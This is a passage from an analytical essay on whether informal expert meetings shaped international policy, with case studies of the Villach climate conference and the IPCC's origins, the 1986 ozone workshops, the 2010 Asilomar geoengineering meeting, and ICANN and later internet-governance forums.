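Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), sponsored the Villach conference with the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, counted 89 participants from 29 countries. They attended as individuals, and the organisers asked them to set aside their national policies. But UNEP and WMO mostly chose scientists who worked for governments, and the chairman, James Bruce, was a senior Canadian official.

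A team led by the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin had prepared a long assessment beforehand, and participants accepted it with little dissent. They estimated that carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases could together have the same effect as a doubling of carbon dioxide as early as 2030. This would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C and raise the sea by 20 to 140 centimetres. They told governments that energy policy could greatly change the rate of warming, and asked the sponsors to set up a task force that would, if necessary, start consideration of a global convention.

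Franz found that the science had hardly changed by the time of Villach, although the meeting is often remembered as the moment when scientists agreed about global warming. The US National Academy of Sciences had given the same temperature range in 1979, and an American panel had stressed the other greenhouse gases in 1983. But the advice had changed. In 1980, scientists at an earlier Villach conference with the same sponsors had thought it premature to plan for managing carbon dioxide.

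Several things made the 1985 group bolder. Its members did not have to answer to a national agency for their conclusions. Many were engineers or biologists who had not worked on climate, and they were startled to learn that serious change might come within their lifetimes. The sponsors also wanted policy advice. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran UNEP, urged participants to discuss a radical shift away from fossil fuels and to recommend a committee on greenhouse gases.

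The ozone negotiations also mattered, because the Vienna Convention, a general agreement to protect the ozone layer that governments adopted in March 1985, made a climate treaty look possible. The American panel of 1983 had thought that international environmental pacts rarely succeeded. Thomas Malone, who had led the board that oversaw the panel, advised Congress in 1984 to show "caution not panic". At Villach he said he had changed his mind and that it was time to start work on a convention. He called the importance of the other greenhouse gases a surprise, although the panel had discussed them in its report. He seems to have changed his view of what was politically possible more than his view of the climate, which fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows better than Haas's theory of expert communities.

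### How the findings reached governments

The organisers did little to publicise the conclusions, and Bruce recalled that WMO and UNEP used the report mainly as an internal document. It reached a wider audience through Gordon Goodman, a British biologist who ran the Beijer Institute, a research centre in Stockholm. Goodman had attended Villach and advised the World Commission on Environment and Development, which Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway chaired at the UN's request. Several people involved credited him with drafting the climate passages of the commission's 1987 report, which rely almost entirely on Villach and paraphrase its text. The commission's report led to a substantial discussion of climate change in the UN General Assembly. This is a level 2 outcome with a documented link.

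US Department of Energy officials who attended the conference wanted a weaker statement. They went home and complained loudly that the group was too unrepresentative to dictate international action. Franz thought their complaints brought the report more attention in the United States.

Tolba made the most important use of the Villach findings. He began consulting WMO and ICSU about a convention and wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging the United States to act. The conference gave him an international scientific finding to cite, but it did not give him the idea of a convention, and he might have acted without it. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) reports that UNEP had already called for a climate convention in a 1985 planning document.

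### The advisory group, Bellagio and Toronto

In July 1986 the sponsors created the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, the task force that participants had requested. Each of the three sponsors chose two of the group's six members. The group had no budget, no clear list of subjects and no duty to report to governments, or even to the sponsors' own governing bodies. Bolin, a member, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". One observer compared the members to private consultants for the heads of the sponsoring organisations.

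Goodman, another member, obtained money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in the autumn of 1987. About 50 scientists and technical experts met at Villach to discuss the effects of warming. A smaller group, which included some government officials, then met at Bellagio in Italy to discuss policy. They proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade, a figure based mainly on how fast trees could migrate as the climate warmed. They estimated that this could require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to 66 per cent.

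Agrawala objected that scientists could not justify a single threshold for all natural and social systems, and that they were not specially qualified to decide how much warming society should tolerate. He was right on both points, but a numerical proposal gave governments something definite to accept or reject, which several participants said was the intention.

The idea of a temperature limit outlasted the advisory group. In 1990 one of the group's working groups discussed limiting total warming to 1 or 2°C. The European Union adopted the 2°C figure in 1996, and governments endorsed it in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009. The workshops plausibly contributed to these decisions, but the economist William Nordhaus had already discussed a limit of about 2°C in the 1970s.

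In June 1988 the Canadian government hosted a much larger conference in Toronto. The 341 delegates included 20 politicians and ambassadors and 118 policy advisers, lawyers and senior officials, though none could make commitments for a government. Bruce and the conference's director, Howard Ferguson, had both been at Bellagio. The organisers gave the working group chairs a briefing paper by Jill Jäger, who had edited the Bellagio report. Delegates called for the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005.

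That target was far weaker than the cut the Bellagio group had calculated. Participants disagree about where the target came from. The energy working group estimated that better efficiency could provide half the reduction and cleaner energy sources the other half. Environmental groups were also lobbying for a target, and some participants remembered the figure as a compromise between the scientists' number and what governments might accept. The Bellagio group contributed the idea of setting a target with a date. Some governments later used the 20 per cent figure as a benchmark, so the Toronto target rates level 2.

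### Why the United States wanted an intergovernmental panel

Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund, who helped to organise the 1987 workshops, wrote in 1989 that the Bellagio workshop had provided a basis for the Toronto conference's recommendations, and that Toronto had given impetus to the founding of the IPCC. The dates, most of them from Agrawala, contradict his claim about the IPCC.

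| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1985 | Scientists meet at Villach |
| 1986 | US agencies discuss Tolba's letter and settle on proposing an intergovernmental assessment |
| July 1986 | The three sponsors create the advisory group |
| June 1987 | WMO's executive council calls for an intergovernmental body to assess climate change |
| September to November 1987 | Experts meet at Villach and Bellagio |
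| March 1988 | WMO asks governments whether they want to join the proposed panel |
| June 1988 | Delegates meet in Toronto |
| November 1988 | The IPCC holds its first session |

WMO's council had called for the panel before the 1987 workshops and a year before the Toronto conference, so neither can have prompted the decision. They may have made governments more interested in taking part.

Agrawala, who had worked for the IPCC in 1994 and 1995, traced the panel to a disagreement within the US government over Tolba's letter. The Department of Energy argued that the Villach report could not justify a convention because government officials had not prepared the report. The department also had a rival assessment under way that competed for many of the same scientists. The White House thought the evidence inconclusive and feared expensive policies. The State Department and the Environmental Protection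 Agency (EPA) favoured a convention but wanted governments to help settle the scientific disputes first.

An intergovernmental assessment would give the Department of Energy official experts, the White House more time, and the State Department and the EPA an international process that made a convention more likely. American officials also wanted to stop Tolba from controlling climate policy as he had controlled the ozone talks, where he had alienated several US allies in Latin America. They therefore proposed that WMO and UNEP run the panel jointly.

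Other governments had reasons to agree. The United States was the UN's largest funder and had great influence in both agencies. Limits on carbon dioxide would also affect whole economies, so governments wanted their own experts involved. Peter Usher of UNEP recalled that governments distrusted the advisory group and thought its membership was too narrow.

Some of this history is still unclear. The United States never formally sent WMO its detailed proposal for the panel, partly because its own representative there disliked the idea, and WMO circulated a slightly modified version. The WMO resolutions establish the sequence of events, but the account of the agencies' motives relies heavily on a 1995 history by Alan Hecht and Dennis Tirpak, who had both worked on climate policy for the US government.

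### Did the scientists lose control of the subject?

These events suggest that the scientists lost control of climate policy because they got governments' attention, which is largely right in the case of the IPCC. The Department of Energy had complained about the Villach report in particular, and the panel was designed to address that complaint. Government representatives approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, while nobody outside the Villach conference had to approve its statement. The advisory group held its last meeting in 1990.

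But the scientists had little control to lose, because in 1985 no group of influential governments was pressing for a climate convention, as groups had for ozone and acid rain, and the advisory group had no means of creating one. The scientists also kept much of their influence over the assessments, since Bolin became the IPCC's first chairman and scientists continued to write the reports. Some preferred the division of labour. According to the International Science Council, ICSU's successor, those involved in the Villach meetings thought research should remain independent of governments. This is the organisation's account of its own past, but it fits ICSU's decision to concentrate on research.

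Handing the subject to governments was probably necessary for a treaty. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, told Agrawala that the panel had educated many officials and made them more willing to negotiate. Government involvement also led many people to regard the panel's summaries as political bargains, which has sometimes hurt its credibility.

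Governments' interest had other causes besides Villach. In June 1988 a heatwave struck the United States, and the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that global warming had begun. So many journalists came to the Toronto conference that the organisers had to add press rooms. The heat helps to explain why the public and national leaders took notice that summer, but not why WMO had called for a panel a year earlier. Individual politicians and officials also mattered. Canada's environment minister, Tom McMillan, had offered in May 1986 to host the conference, two years before the heatwave.

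The success of the ozone talks is harder to separate from the effect of Villach, because it encouraged both Tolba and the scientists. Franz therefore warned that some of the forces behind the Villach conclusions may have put climate on the international agenda directly. If so, the conference was partly a channel for those forces.

Without Villach, Tolba would probably still have pressed for a convention and the United States would probably still have wanted to slow him down, so governments would likely have created some official assessment within a few years. The conference made that happen sooner and gave American officials a specific example of what they did not want. The IPCC is a level 3 outcome with a documented link to Villach, though it was not the body that participants had asked for. The 1992 convention is level 4, but its link to Villach is no more than plausible, because so much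 official work came between them.

### The ozone workshops of 1986

The Vienna Convention that encouraged the Villach scientists did not limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in aerosol sprays, refrigerators and foam that were destroying ozone. Negotiators had tried and failed to add a protocol that did. The European Community wanted to cap the capacity to produce CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on most aerosol uses. The Community already had a production cap, and the United States and some Nordic countries had banned most CFC aerosols, so each side was asking the other to adopt its own policy.

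In May 1985 UNEP's governing council decided that experts should hold a workshop before negotiations resumed. The workshop was meant to develop "a more common understanding of factors affecting the ozone layer", including the costs and effects of possible controls. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay, quotes this phrase from a history of the treaty by Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator. In *Opening Statement* (1986), a speech he gave as UNEP's deputy head, Mansfield called the council's move a "creative decision" to step back from the failed talks.

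Experts from 23 countries met in Rome in May 1986, and experts from 26 met at Leesburg, Virginia, that September. Industry associations attended both meetings. These workshops are borderline examples of informal elite meetings, since governments had ordered them and every country was invited. But participants had no power to decide anything. Benedick, who chaired the Leesburg meeting, told participants there that they had come "to discuss and exchange views in a spirit of free inquiry", according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986).

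The Rome meeting settled little. UNEP had sent out more than 170 requests for data on CFCs and received 18 replies. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986), participants could not agree on a forecast for growth in CFC production between 1985 and 2050. They agreed only that researchers should test rates between 0 and 5 per cent a year, which over 65 years range from no growth to a 24-fold increase. Still, researchers could compare policies over a range that both sides accepted.

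Participants at Leesburg compared ways of controlling CFC emissions. John Hoffman of the EPA calculated that 84 per cent of the CFC-11 released in 1987 would still be in the air in 2000. Merely keeping concentrations from rising would therefore require an 85 per cent cut in emissions. Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, found that neither a cap at existing capacity nor an aerosol ban would be enough. To get around the old dispute, Canadian officials suggested giving each country an emissions limit and letting it choose how to meet it. Several experts favoured taking some action soon and revising it as the science improved.

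Benedick had seen broad agreement at Leesburg that CFCs were destroying ozone, that the risk justified controls, and that the controls had to be global, fair and adjustable. Mansfield listed these points when formal talks opened in December 1986. Governments had already accepted some of this. According to UNEP, a British official had said at a planning meeting in September 1985 that nobody still questioned the need to control CFCs, only the method. The workshops probably contributed most by showing both sides that their preferred methods would not be enough. They left the negotiators to decide the size and timing of the cuts and which chemicals to include.

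The final treaty's definition of CFC consumption closely resembles a proposal from Leesburg. Ingrid Kökeritz of Sweden proposed limiting each country's net use of CFCs, calculated as production plus imports minus exports, and participants suggested calling this "consumption". The Montreal Protocol, which 24 states signed on 16 September 1987, limits consumption and defines it with the same formula, although it leaves out CFCs inside traded products. The negotiators could have arrived at the formula themselves, but UNEP recorded that Usher had described the workshops' findings at the first negotiating session. The treaty is a level 4 outcome with a documented link to the workshops, though the record does not show how much they changed its terms.

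Official sponsorship helped because the results could be used in formal talks. The organisers had proposed dates for those talks more than a year before Leesburg's findings reached the negotiators. Benedick chaired the workshop and then led the US delegation, so he did not need to persuade another official to read the report. The Foreign Service Journal (2010), a magazine for American diplomats, credited him with using Leesburg to persuade sceptical industry representatives that the threat was real and that they should accept an international agreement.

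Other causes of the treaty were at least as important. In 1985 British scientists had reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and Mansfield said that renewed concern about it had added urgency. At the Leesburg workshop, however, the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson had advised participants not to let the hole influence their approach until researchers understood it better. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) credits the Reagan administration with significant leadership on ozone despite its general dislike of regulation. The problem was also simpler than climate change. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* points to clear stakes, available substitutes and a limited number of interested parties. Workshops like these would have had a much harder task with fossil fuels, even with the same official support.

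### Asilomar again, 2010

In March 2010 more than 175 people from at least 15 countries met for five days at Asilomar to discuss climate intervention, also called geoengineering. Biologists had discussed gene splicing there in 1975. Some proposals would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying seawater into clouds to brighten them. Others would remove carbon dioxide from the air.

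The organisers hoped to repeat what the biologists had done. The invitation letter, reproduced by OCB (2017), an American ocean research programme, promised strategies for reducing the risks of experiments. *Concerns Abound as Geoengineering Conference Opens*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, reported that the stated goal was to develop "norms and guidelines" for controlled experimentation. The meeting was not intended to choose between techniques or to decide whether anyone should use them.

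Much of the criticism concerned the main sponsor, the Climate Response Fund, a non-profit organisation led by the oceanographer Margaret Leinen. Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist at the Carnegie Institution, did not fundamentally object to the planned discussions, but he wrote in *Joe Romm post and comment on attending the Asilomar meeting* (Caldeira 2010) that Leinen appeared to be using the participants' credibility to legitimise the fund and help it raise money "for poorly defined purposes". Grist's *On the eve of landmark climate manipulation conference* reported an allegation that the fund had close financial ties to a geoengineering company. The board replied that the fund existed to pay for conferences and discussions.

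Commercial interests were present at the meeting. Mother Jones' *Geoengineering for Fun and Profit (Asilomar Dispatch 4)* (2010) interviewed Dan Whaley, head of Climos, a company researching whether adding iron to the sea could make plankton absorb more carbon dioxide. The field had almost no money at the time, but rules for experiments could have affected such a company's future. Environmental and social campaigners had a broader objection. ETC Group's *Lettre ouverte au Climate Response Fund et au Comité organisateur scientifique* (2010), an open letter to the organisers, expressed their deep concern that a private body was convening the discussion at all.

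Participants ended by calling for more research and a wider discussion with governments and the public, according to KQED. The organisers published a report that November with general principles, such as serving the collective benefit and involving the public, but no agency turned them into rules. The conference rates level 1.

Two differences from 1975 probably mattered more than the dispute over sponsorship. In 1975 the biologists were observing a moratorium and needed an agreement before they could resume their experiments, and an NIH committee was waiting to write guidelines for them. In 2010 few scientists had outdoor experiments to resume, and no government body had asked for the conference's advice. A small group of British academics had more success by sending five principles for geoengineering research to a House of Commons committee that had asked for advice as part of an inquiry.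 The committee endorsed the principles the same month the Asilomar conference met.

Governments have since discussed climate intervention mainly in official negotiations. In October 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention agreed that countries should avoid interventions that might harm biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for them, with an exception for small studies. The decision is not binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, voted to regulate adding iron and similar materials to the ocean, but too few have ratified the amendment for it to take effect. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, governments could not agree even to set up an expert group on reflecting sunlight.

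As of 2026, no binding international agreement specifically covers cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Tennessee and Florida have banned releasing substances into the air to alter the weather or sunlight, while a British government agency has funded research that includes small outdoor experiments.

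## Was internet governance decided in informal meetings?

The US government was already paying the engineers who ran the internet's system of names and numbers in the 1990s, whereas the climate scientists at Villach had to get governments interested in their subject. From 1996 to 1998, engineers, companies and lawyers argued in committees, open forums and private talks about who should take over the system. A small private group wrote the bylaws of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), but it was the US government that chose ICANN for the job. The government kept final authority until 2016. Meetings in 2013 and 2014 probably helped bring forward the transfer of that authority, which the government had promised in 1998.

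### Names, numbers and the root

Every computer on the internet needs a unique number, called an IP address, so that other machines can send it data. The domain name system lets people use names such as www.gao.gov by translating them into these numbers. The last part of a name, such as .gov or .com, is the top-level domain. The root is the master list of top-level domains, with directions to the database for each. In 1998 thirteen root servers held the list, and twelve of them copied it daily from the thirteenth, the "A" server. Whoever controlled that server's list could in practice decide which top-level domains existed, because most users could not reach a domain missing from it.

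Two government contractors did most of the work of managing internet names and numbers. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had kept the lists of names and numbers since he was a graduate student. People called his operation the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), but legally it was only a set of tasks under a Defense Department contract. A US official estimated in 1997 that running it for another year would cost less than $500,000. Network Solutions, a company in Virginia, ran the "A" server and registered names in .com, .net and .org under an agreement with the National Science Foundation.

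In 1995 the foundation let Network Solutions charge $50 a year for each domain name, just as businesses were discovering the web. By the start of 2001 the market for registering names was worth about $1.5 billion a year, according to *The Problem of the Root*, the introduction to a history of the dispute. Rival companies wanted new top-level domains to sell. Trademark owners complained that strangers were registering their brands, and foreign governments asked why the United States should control a worldwide network. The US government had to reach a decision by September 1998, when Network Solutions' agreement was due to expire.

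### An agreement without access to the root

In May 1996, Postel proposed up to 50 new registries with as many as 150 new top-level domains between them. Many other engineers objected, and redrafting the proposal did not produce agreement. That September, IANA and the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation close to the engineers, set up the International Ad Hoc Committee to settle the matter. Two UN agencies, the World Intellectual Property Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), took part. The committee had no legal authority over the root.

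Its final plan, published in February 1997, was more modest than Postel's. It proposed seven new top-level domains, and competing companies would sell names in all of them through a non-profit consortium. Anyone who registered a name would have to accept mediation and arbitration if a trademark owner objected. ICANNWiki's *gTLD-MoU* notes that the plan would also have moved management of the system from the US government to a self-regulatory organisation. The ITU invited governments and companies to sign. By September, about 150 organisations had signed, including Deutsche Telekom and the American carrier MCI, but only one government had.

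The United States would not let the plan take effect. *US Seeks Alternative Domain Name Plan* (Vesely, 1997) reported on 2 May that the Clinton administration was dissatisfied with the plan and had told a working group to amend it. In June the National Science Foundation ordered Network Solutions not to add new top-level domains while the government reviewed its policy. By September the committee's successor had approved ten companies to sell names, but there were no new top-level domains in which to sell them.

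Larry Irving, the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for the subject, explained the objection to Congress that month. In *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Irving on Basic Research*, Irving (1997) said the structures proposed so far were "not adequately democratic or representative" of internet users. Critics had called the committee exclusive and said it had too few business members. But Irving also reported that most people who mentioned the committee's plan in comments to the government had supported it, so lack of support does not fully explain the objection. The administration also opposed letting intergovernmental bodies help manage names and addresses, and two of them had helped produce this plan.

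The committee did influence later US policy. NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement from the branch of the Commerce Department that Irving ran, acknowledged that the government's first proposal had adopted elements of the committee's agreement and of Postel's drafts. For example, both the agreement and the later US policy included competition between sellers of names. This documented link puts the committee at level 2.

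In January 1998, Postel emailed the operators of the root servers that neither Network Solutions nor the government ran, and asked them to copy the list from his machine instead of the "A" server. Most did. His copy was identical, so users noticed nothing, but he could later have used the arrangement to add domains by himself. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, told him to reverse the change. Postel complied and described the episode as a test.

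### The White Paper and the cancelled meeting

Two days after Postel's email, the government published a proposal for binding rules, known as the Green Paper. After receiving more than 650 comments, the government dropped the idea of making rules and instead issued a policy statement in June, known as the White Paper, which had no legal force. The government offered to sign an agreement with a new non-profit corporation that internet companies, engineers and users would form. It said the corporation should have its headquarters in the United States and an international board with no government officials on it. The government hoped to hand over its role before 2000, and by 30 September 2000 at the latest.

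Some people took this invitation literally and organised the International Forum on the White Paper. About 150 people came to the first meeting, in a hotel in Reston, Virginia, in July 1998. Anyone could attend, and committees met in the corners of one noisy room. Magaziner gave an opening speech and left, and Postel sent a letter wishing the participants success. The forum met again in Geneva, Singapore and Buenos Aires. The Boston Working Group (1998), formed by people who wanted to continue the forum's work, counted more than 1,000 forum participants in all.

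These meetings were open, so they were not informal elite meetings, but the last stage was to include a closed session. Harvard's Berkman Center planned to have 20 to 30 invited people meet on 12 and 13 September to turn the forum's points of agreement into a document for the government, which a public meeting would debate a week later. The center cancelled the closed session on 5 September. Nesson, Lessig and colleagues (1998) explained in *Berkman Center White Paper Meeting Cancelled* that IANA and Network Solutions, previously the two most opposed parties, were making progress in private.

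Tech Monitor (1998), which had followed the forum all summer, reported that IANA had never committed to attending and finally refused, after which Network Solutions stopped promising to come. It also reported a rumour that Magaziner had telephoned Postel and Tamar Frankel, the law professor who chaired the forum, and told them to sort things out. Frankel would not confirm it, though she said Magaziner's team might have said it wanted a quick conclusion. The rumour fits the government's end-of-month deadline but remains unconfirmed.

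### How Postel's draft became ICANN

On 17 September IANA and Network Solutions published joint draft bylaws for a corporation called ICANN. IANA revised the text, and Postel sent it to the Commerce Department on 2 October. He had worked on it with a lawyer, Joe Sims, and the drafting took place in private.

Postel was also mainly responsible for choosing the first board, according to *Department of Commerce* (2000), a report by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. He wanted people with good reputations who had stayed out of the dispute. This made them look neutral, but most knew little about domain names and were expected to rely on Postel. He died on 16 October, before the government made its decision.

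The department received four proposals that rivalled ICANN's and gave the public ten days to comment on all five. Burr (1998), in *Becky Burr, Associate Administrator of NTIA for International Affairs sends letter*, told ICANN's backers on 20 October that the comments favoured their structure. But she shared many of the critics' concerns and urged ICANN to consult two of its rivals, the Boston Working Group and the Open Root Server Confederation. Esther Dyson, a technology investor and publisher who had become chairman of ICANN's board, sent back revised bylaws on 6 November. Dyson (1998), in *Transmittal Letter from Esther Dyson to Becky Burr*, explained which changes the board had accepted.

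| Subject | Draft of 2 October | Board's decision by 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Election of nine directors by a general membership | Only if the first board found it workable | Compulsory, as the Boston group wanted |
| Minutes | Approval "promptly" | Approval within 21 days; the Boston group had asked for 30 |
| Requests to reconsider decisions | For board decisions | For all the corporation's decisions |
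| Conflict-of-interest policy | Optional | Compulsory |
| Budget | Fewer controls | Submission to the board three months before the financial year, expenses listed by item where practical, a vote of the full board, then publication |
| Veto over the budget for ICANN's specialist bodies | None | Refused, although the Open Root group wanted it |
| Specialist bodies' right to elect directors | Three bodies, three directors each | Kept, although the Open Root group opposed it |

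The government thus chose Postel's text, with amendments it had prompted. The Commerce Department signed an agreement with ICANN on 25 November. It told GAO that it had judged ICANN the best available partner, but had never determined that ICANN's proposal represented a consensus of internet users. The critics' main gain was that ICANN let internet users elect five directors in 2000, but ICANN abolished such elections two years later.

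ICANN is a level 3 outcome, and its link to the private drafting is documented. But the government had already asked for a corporation of this kind and described it in detail, so one would almost certainly have been created without the talks between IANA and Network Solutions. The talks affected who ran ICANN and what its bylaws contained. A compromise written by 20 or 30 people at Harvard might have given ordinary users a more secure role, but the group might also have failed to agree before the deadline.

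Some critics thought the government had picked Postel's group in advance. One expert made this accusation to GAO, and the White Paper did predict that the organisers would want Postel and his staff involved. GAO accepted the department's account that it had not selected the board, but Magaziner, who worked at the White House and not in the department, helped recruit Dyson. Lawrence Lessig of Harvard objected more broadly to leaving the task to private parties, saying they were creating "the most significant jurisdiction since the Louisiana purchase" without constitutional review.

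The best evidence that US backing was decisive comes from comparing the plans of 1997 and 1998. Postel supported both, but the US government blocked the first, which had about 150 signatories, and recognised the second. The comparison is imperfect because by 1998 Postel had also negotiated with Network Solutions. But the company still resisted ICANN's authority afterwards, and gave way only under pressure from the Commerce Department.

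The department could apply that pressure because it had taken over the agreement with Network Solutions. Nobody at a private meeting could have imposed the terms of the 6 October 1998 deal, reported in Route Fifty's *Proposal would create corporation to manage IP addresses and DNS* (1998). The company had to open .com, .net and .org to competing sellers from March 1999 and share its databases and expertise with ICANN. In return, it could keep registering names until September 2000.

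The open forum had a weaker influence. *The Problem of the Root* describes it as "bypassed and superseded by more powerful forces", but credits it with creating a lasting expectation of public participation. Burr's insistence that ICANN consult its critics gives this some support, but the White Paper had already called for representation and open procedures before the forum first met.

### Montevideo, São Paulo and the end of US control

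The US government missed its own deadline of September 2000. By 2002 it had extended its agreement with ICANN twice, and GAO told a Senate hearing that the Commerce Department alone would decide when to hand over. In 2005 the government announced that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root. According to the publisher's description of *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*, by the political scientist Milton Mueller, the United States "refused to let go of ICANN for 15 years", which caused international conflicts over sovereignty and American power.

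In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal the extent of American surveillance. The revelations made it much harder for the United States to present itself as a neutral guardian of the internet, even though the surveillance did not depend on control of the root. On 7 October the heads of ten technical organisations, including ICANN and the Internet Society, met in Montevideo, Uruguay, and publicly called for faster "globalization" of ICANN and of the IANA tasks it had inherited from Postel.

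Two days later Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive, met Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. Reports based on Snowden's documents had named her as a target of American spying, which she had condemned at the United Nations. Mueller and Wagner called their alliance one of the most unusual consequences of the crisis. After the meeting Rousseff announced on Twitter that Brazil would host an international conference on internet governance, which became known as NETmundial.

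| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | Newspapers publish the first Snowden disclosures |
| 7 October 2013 | Technical organisations issue the Montevideo Statement |
| 9 October 2013 | Chehadé meets Rousseff |
| 14 March 2014 | The US government announces that it intends to give up its role |
| 23–24 April 2014 | NETmundial takes place in São Paulo |
| 30 September 2016 | The US contract with ICANN expires |

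The conference could not have persuaded the United States to give up its role, because Washington had announced that decision almost six weeks earlier. The prospect of the conference may still have influenced the decision, since American officials would have found it uncomfortable to defend in São Paulo a role that their closest allies among the engineers had just asked them to share. This motive is plausible and fits the timing, but the public record does not establish it.

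The Montevideo Statement has a better claim to have influenced the US government. The government had long argued that the internet's own technical organisations should run it, without control by the United Nations. It therefore could not easily dismiss complaints from ICANN and the Internet Society as attempts to gain control, as it could with complaints from China or Russia. The statement came five months before the announcement and asked for roughly what the United States then offered, so a link is plausible. However, the Snowden disclosures could also explain both events. The organisations issued the statement in response to them, and the disclosures might have led the government to make the same offer without it.

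American officials had another explanation, that they were finishing what they had begun in 1998. Kehl (2015), an analyst at the think tank New America, likewise told a House committee that the transfer was the "logical culmination" of the White Paper. Mueller agreed that private management had been the US aim since the 1990s. The old promise explains why the government had a policy ready to complete and why it insisted that no intergovernmental body take its place, but not why it acted in 2014, after letting the promise lapse for more than thirteen years. As in Kingdon's theory, an outside shock revived an existing solution.

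The transfer took another two and a half years, while ICANN's participants designed a replacement for American oversight and Republicans in Congress tried to delay or prevent the change. The contract expired on 30 September 2016, exactly sixteen years after the latest date in the White Paper. The outcome scale has no obvious place for a government that gives up a power, but level 3 is the nearest because ICANN created a new affiliate to do the IANA work. The 2013 meetings plausibly affected the timing of the transfer, but nobody has shown that they were necessary for it.

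NETmundial was a borderline case of an informal elite meeting. The organisers counted 1,229 participants from 97 countries, and Rousseff opened the conference alongside representatives of companies, engineers and campaigners. CircleID's *NETmundial Multistakeholder Statement Concludes Act One of 2014* (2014) described the final eight-page statement as non-binding and well short of the "Magna Carta for the Internet" that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, had called for in his opening speech. In December 2015 the UN General Assembly took note of the conference in its review of internet policy, which is a documented level 2 outcome but does not commit governments to anything.

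### The NETmundial Initiative

Chehadé tried to use the conference's reputation to establish a permanent body. On 28 August 2014 the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, held an event in Geneva to present the NETmundial Initiative, which it had developed with ICANN. The Forum promised a place where leaders could discuss new policy problems and address them together, according to a summary of its announcement in the Benton Institute's *New Initiative on Internet Governance*. The organisers wanted to go further than the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN conference that many of their guests were about to attend in Istanbul. Participants in the UN conference discussed problems but stopped short of "solutions", which the new body was meant to develop, according to CircleID's *Beyond NETmundial* (2014).

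Many of the groups whose support the organisers needed turned against the project. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, complained that the preparations did not follow the initiative's own stated principles and were far from the process used in Brazil. The Internet Society rejected the initiative, as did the International Chamber of Commerce, a business group that might have been expected to support a project from Davos. In a letter quoted by Domaining Africa, the Chamber said that the initiative "appears to be largely conceived through closed conversations" with only a few interested parties. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who had praised the São Paulo conference, nicknamed the initiative the "Not-Mundial" and thought its faltering might be a good thing.

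The founders, who by then included Brazil's internet steering committee, set up a coordination council anyway, but it never found much support. In February 2016 Lawrence Strickling, the US official in charge of the transfer, asked at a meeting in Madrid why they should persist "if nobody wants" the initiative, according to a participant's tweets collected by Domain Mondo (2016). He also said that some council members had wanted to close that meeting to outsiders. The founders' funding ended on 30 June 2016, and the initiative closed.

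An article in CircleID (2016) was more hopeful and argued that the initiative could move on to new priorities. The initiative's supporters had wanted a fallback in case governments rejected shared management of the internet by states, companies, engineers and campaigners. In December 2015 all 193 UN members endorsed that approach, so the fallback was no longer urgent. This may help explain why the founders let the funding lapse, but it cannot explain the opposition in 2014, when rejection by governments still seemed a real danger and the business and technical groups that most feared it refused to help.

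The NETmundial Initiative briefly reached level 3, since its founders created and funded a body, but no government is known to have changed a policy because of it. ICANN had also begun with a small group writing its rules in private, and it had survived similar complaints. But ICANN had a job that somebody had to do and the backing of a government that could make others cooperate, whereas people who disliked the NETmundial Initiative could stay away.

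### The Internet Governance Forum

At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, many governments wanted to reduce American control over the root of the domain name system, but the United States would not give it up. They agreed instead to create the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where officials, companies and campaigners would discuss internet policy without making decisions. The forum is too open to count as an informal elite meeting, but it is a useful comparison because its founders deliberately gave it no power.

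There is little evidence that the Internet Governance Forum has changed policy. In 2012 a UN working group on improving the forum recommended more tangible results, which suggests that the forum's sponsors had trouble identifying any. According to the forum, when the General Assembly renewed the forum's mandate for ten years in 2015, member states asked for progress on its working methods and on participation from developing countries. Progress on either would not by itself show that any government had acted differently.

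The one documented result is modest. In the preamble to its December 2025 resolution on the information society, the UN General Assembly (2025) listed the outcomes of that year's forum in Norway among the materials it had built on. This is a weak example of level 2, because the same preamble welcomes contributions from almost everyone else who took part in the review. Supporters can also point to what officials from small countries learn at the forum and whom they meet there. These benefits are plausible, but Graz thought researchers could not trace this kind of influence.

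Governments nevertheless made the forum permanent (CADE, *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*), in a resolution they adopted by consensus on 17 December 2025 (ITU, *WSIS+20 Review*). The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* called this "a significant victory". The forum's lack of power probably helped, since a government that disliked what participants said there could simply ignore it. The forum also had a UN mandate from the beginning, so it did not face the questions people raised about who had authorised the NETmundial Initiative.

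## What has Davos changed?

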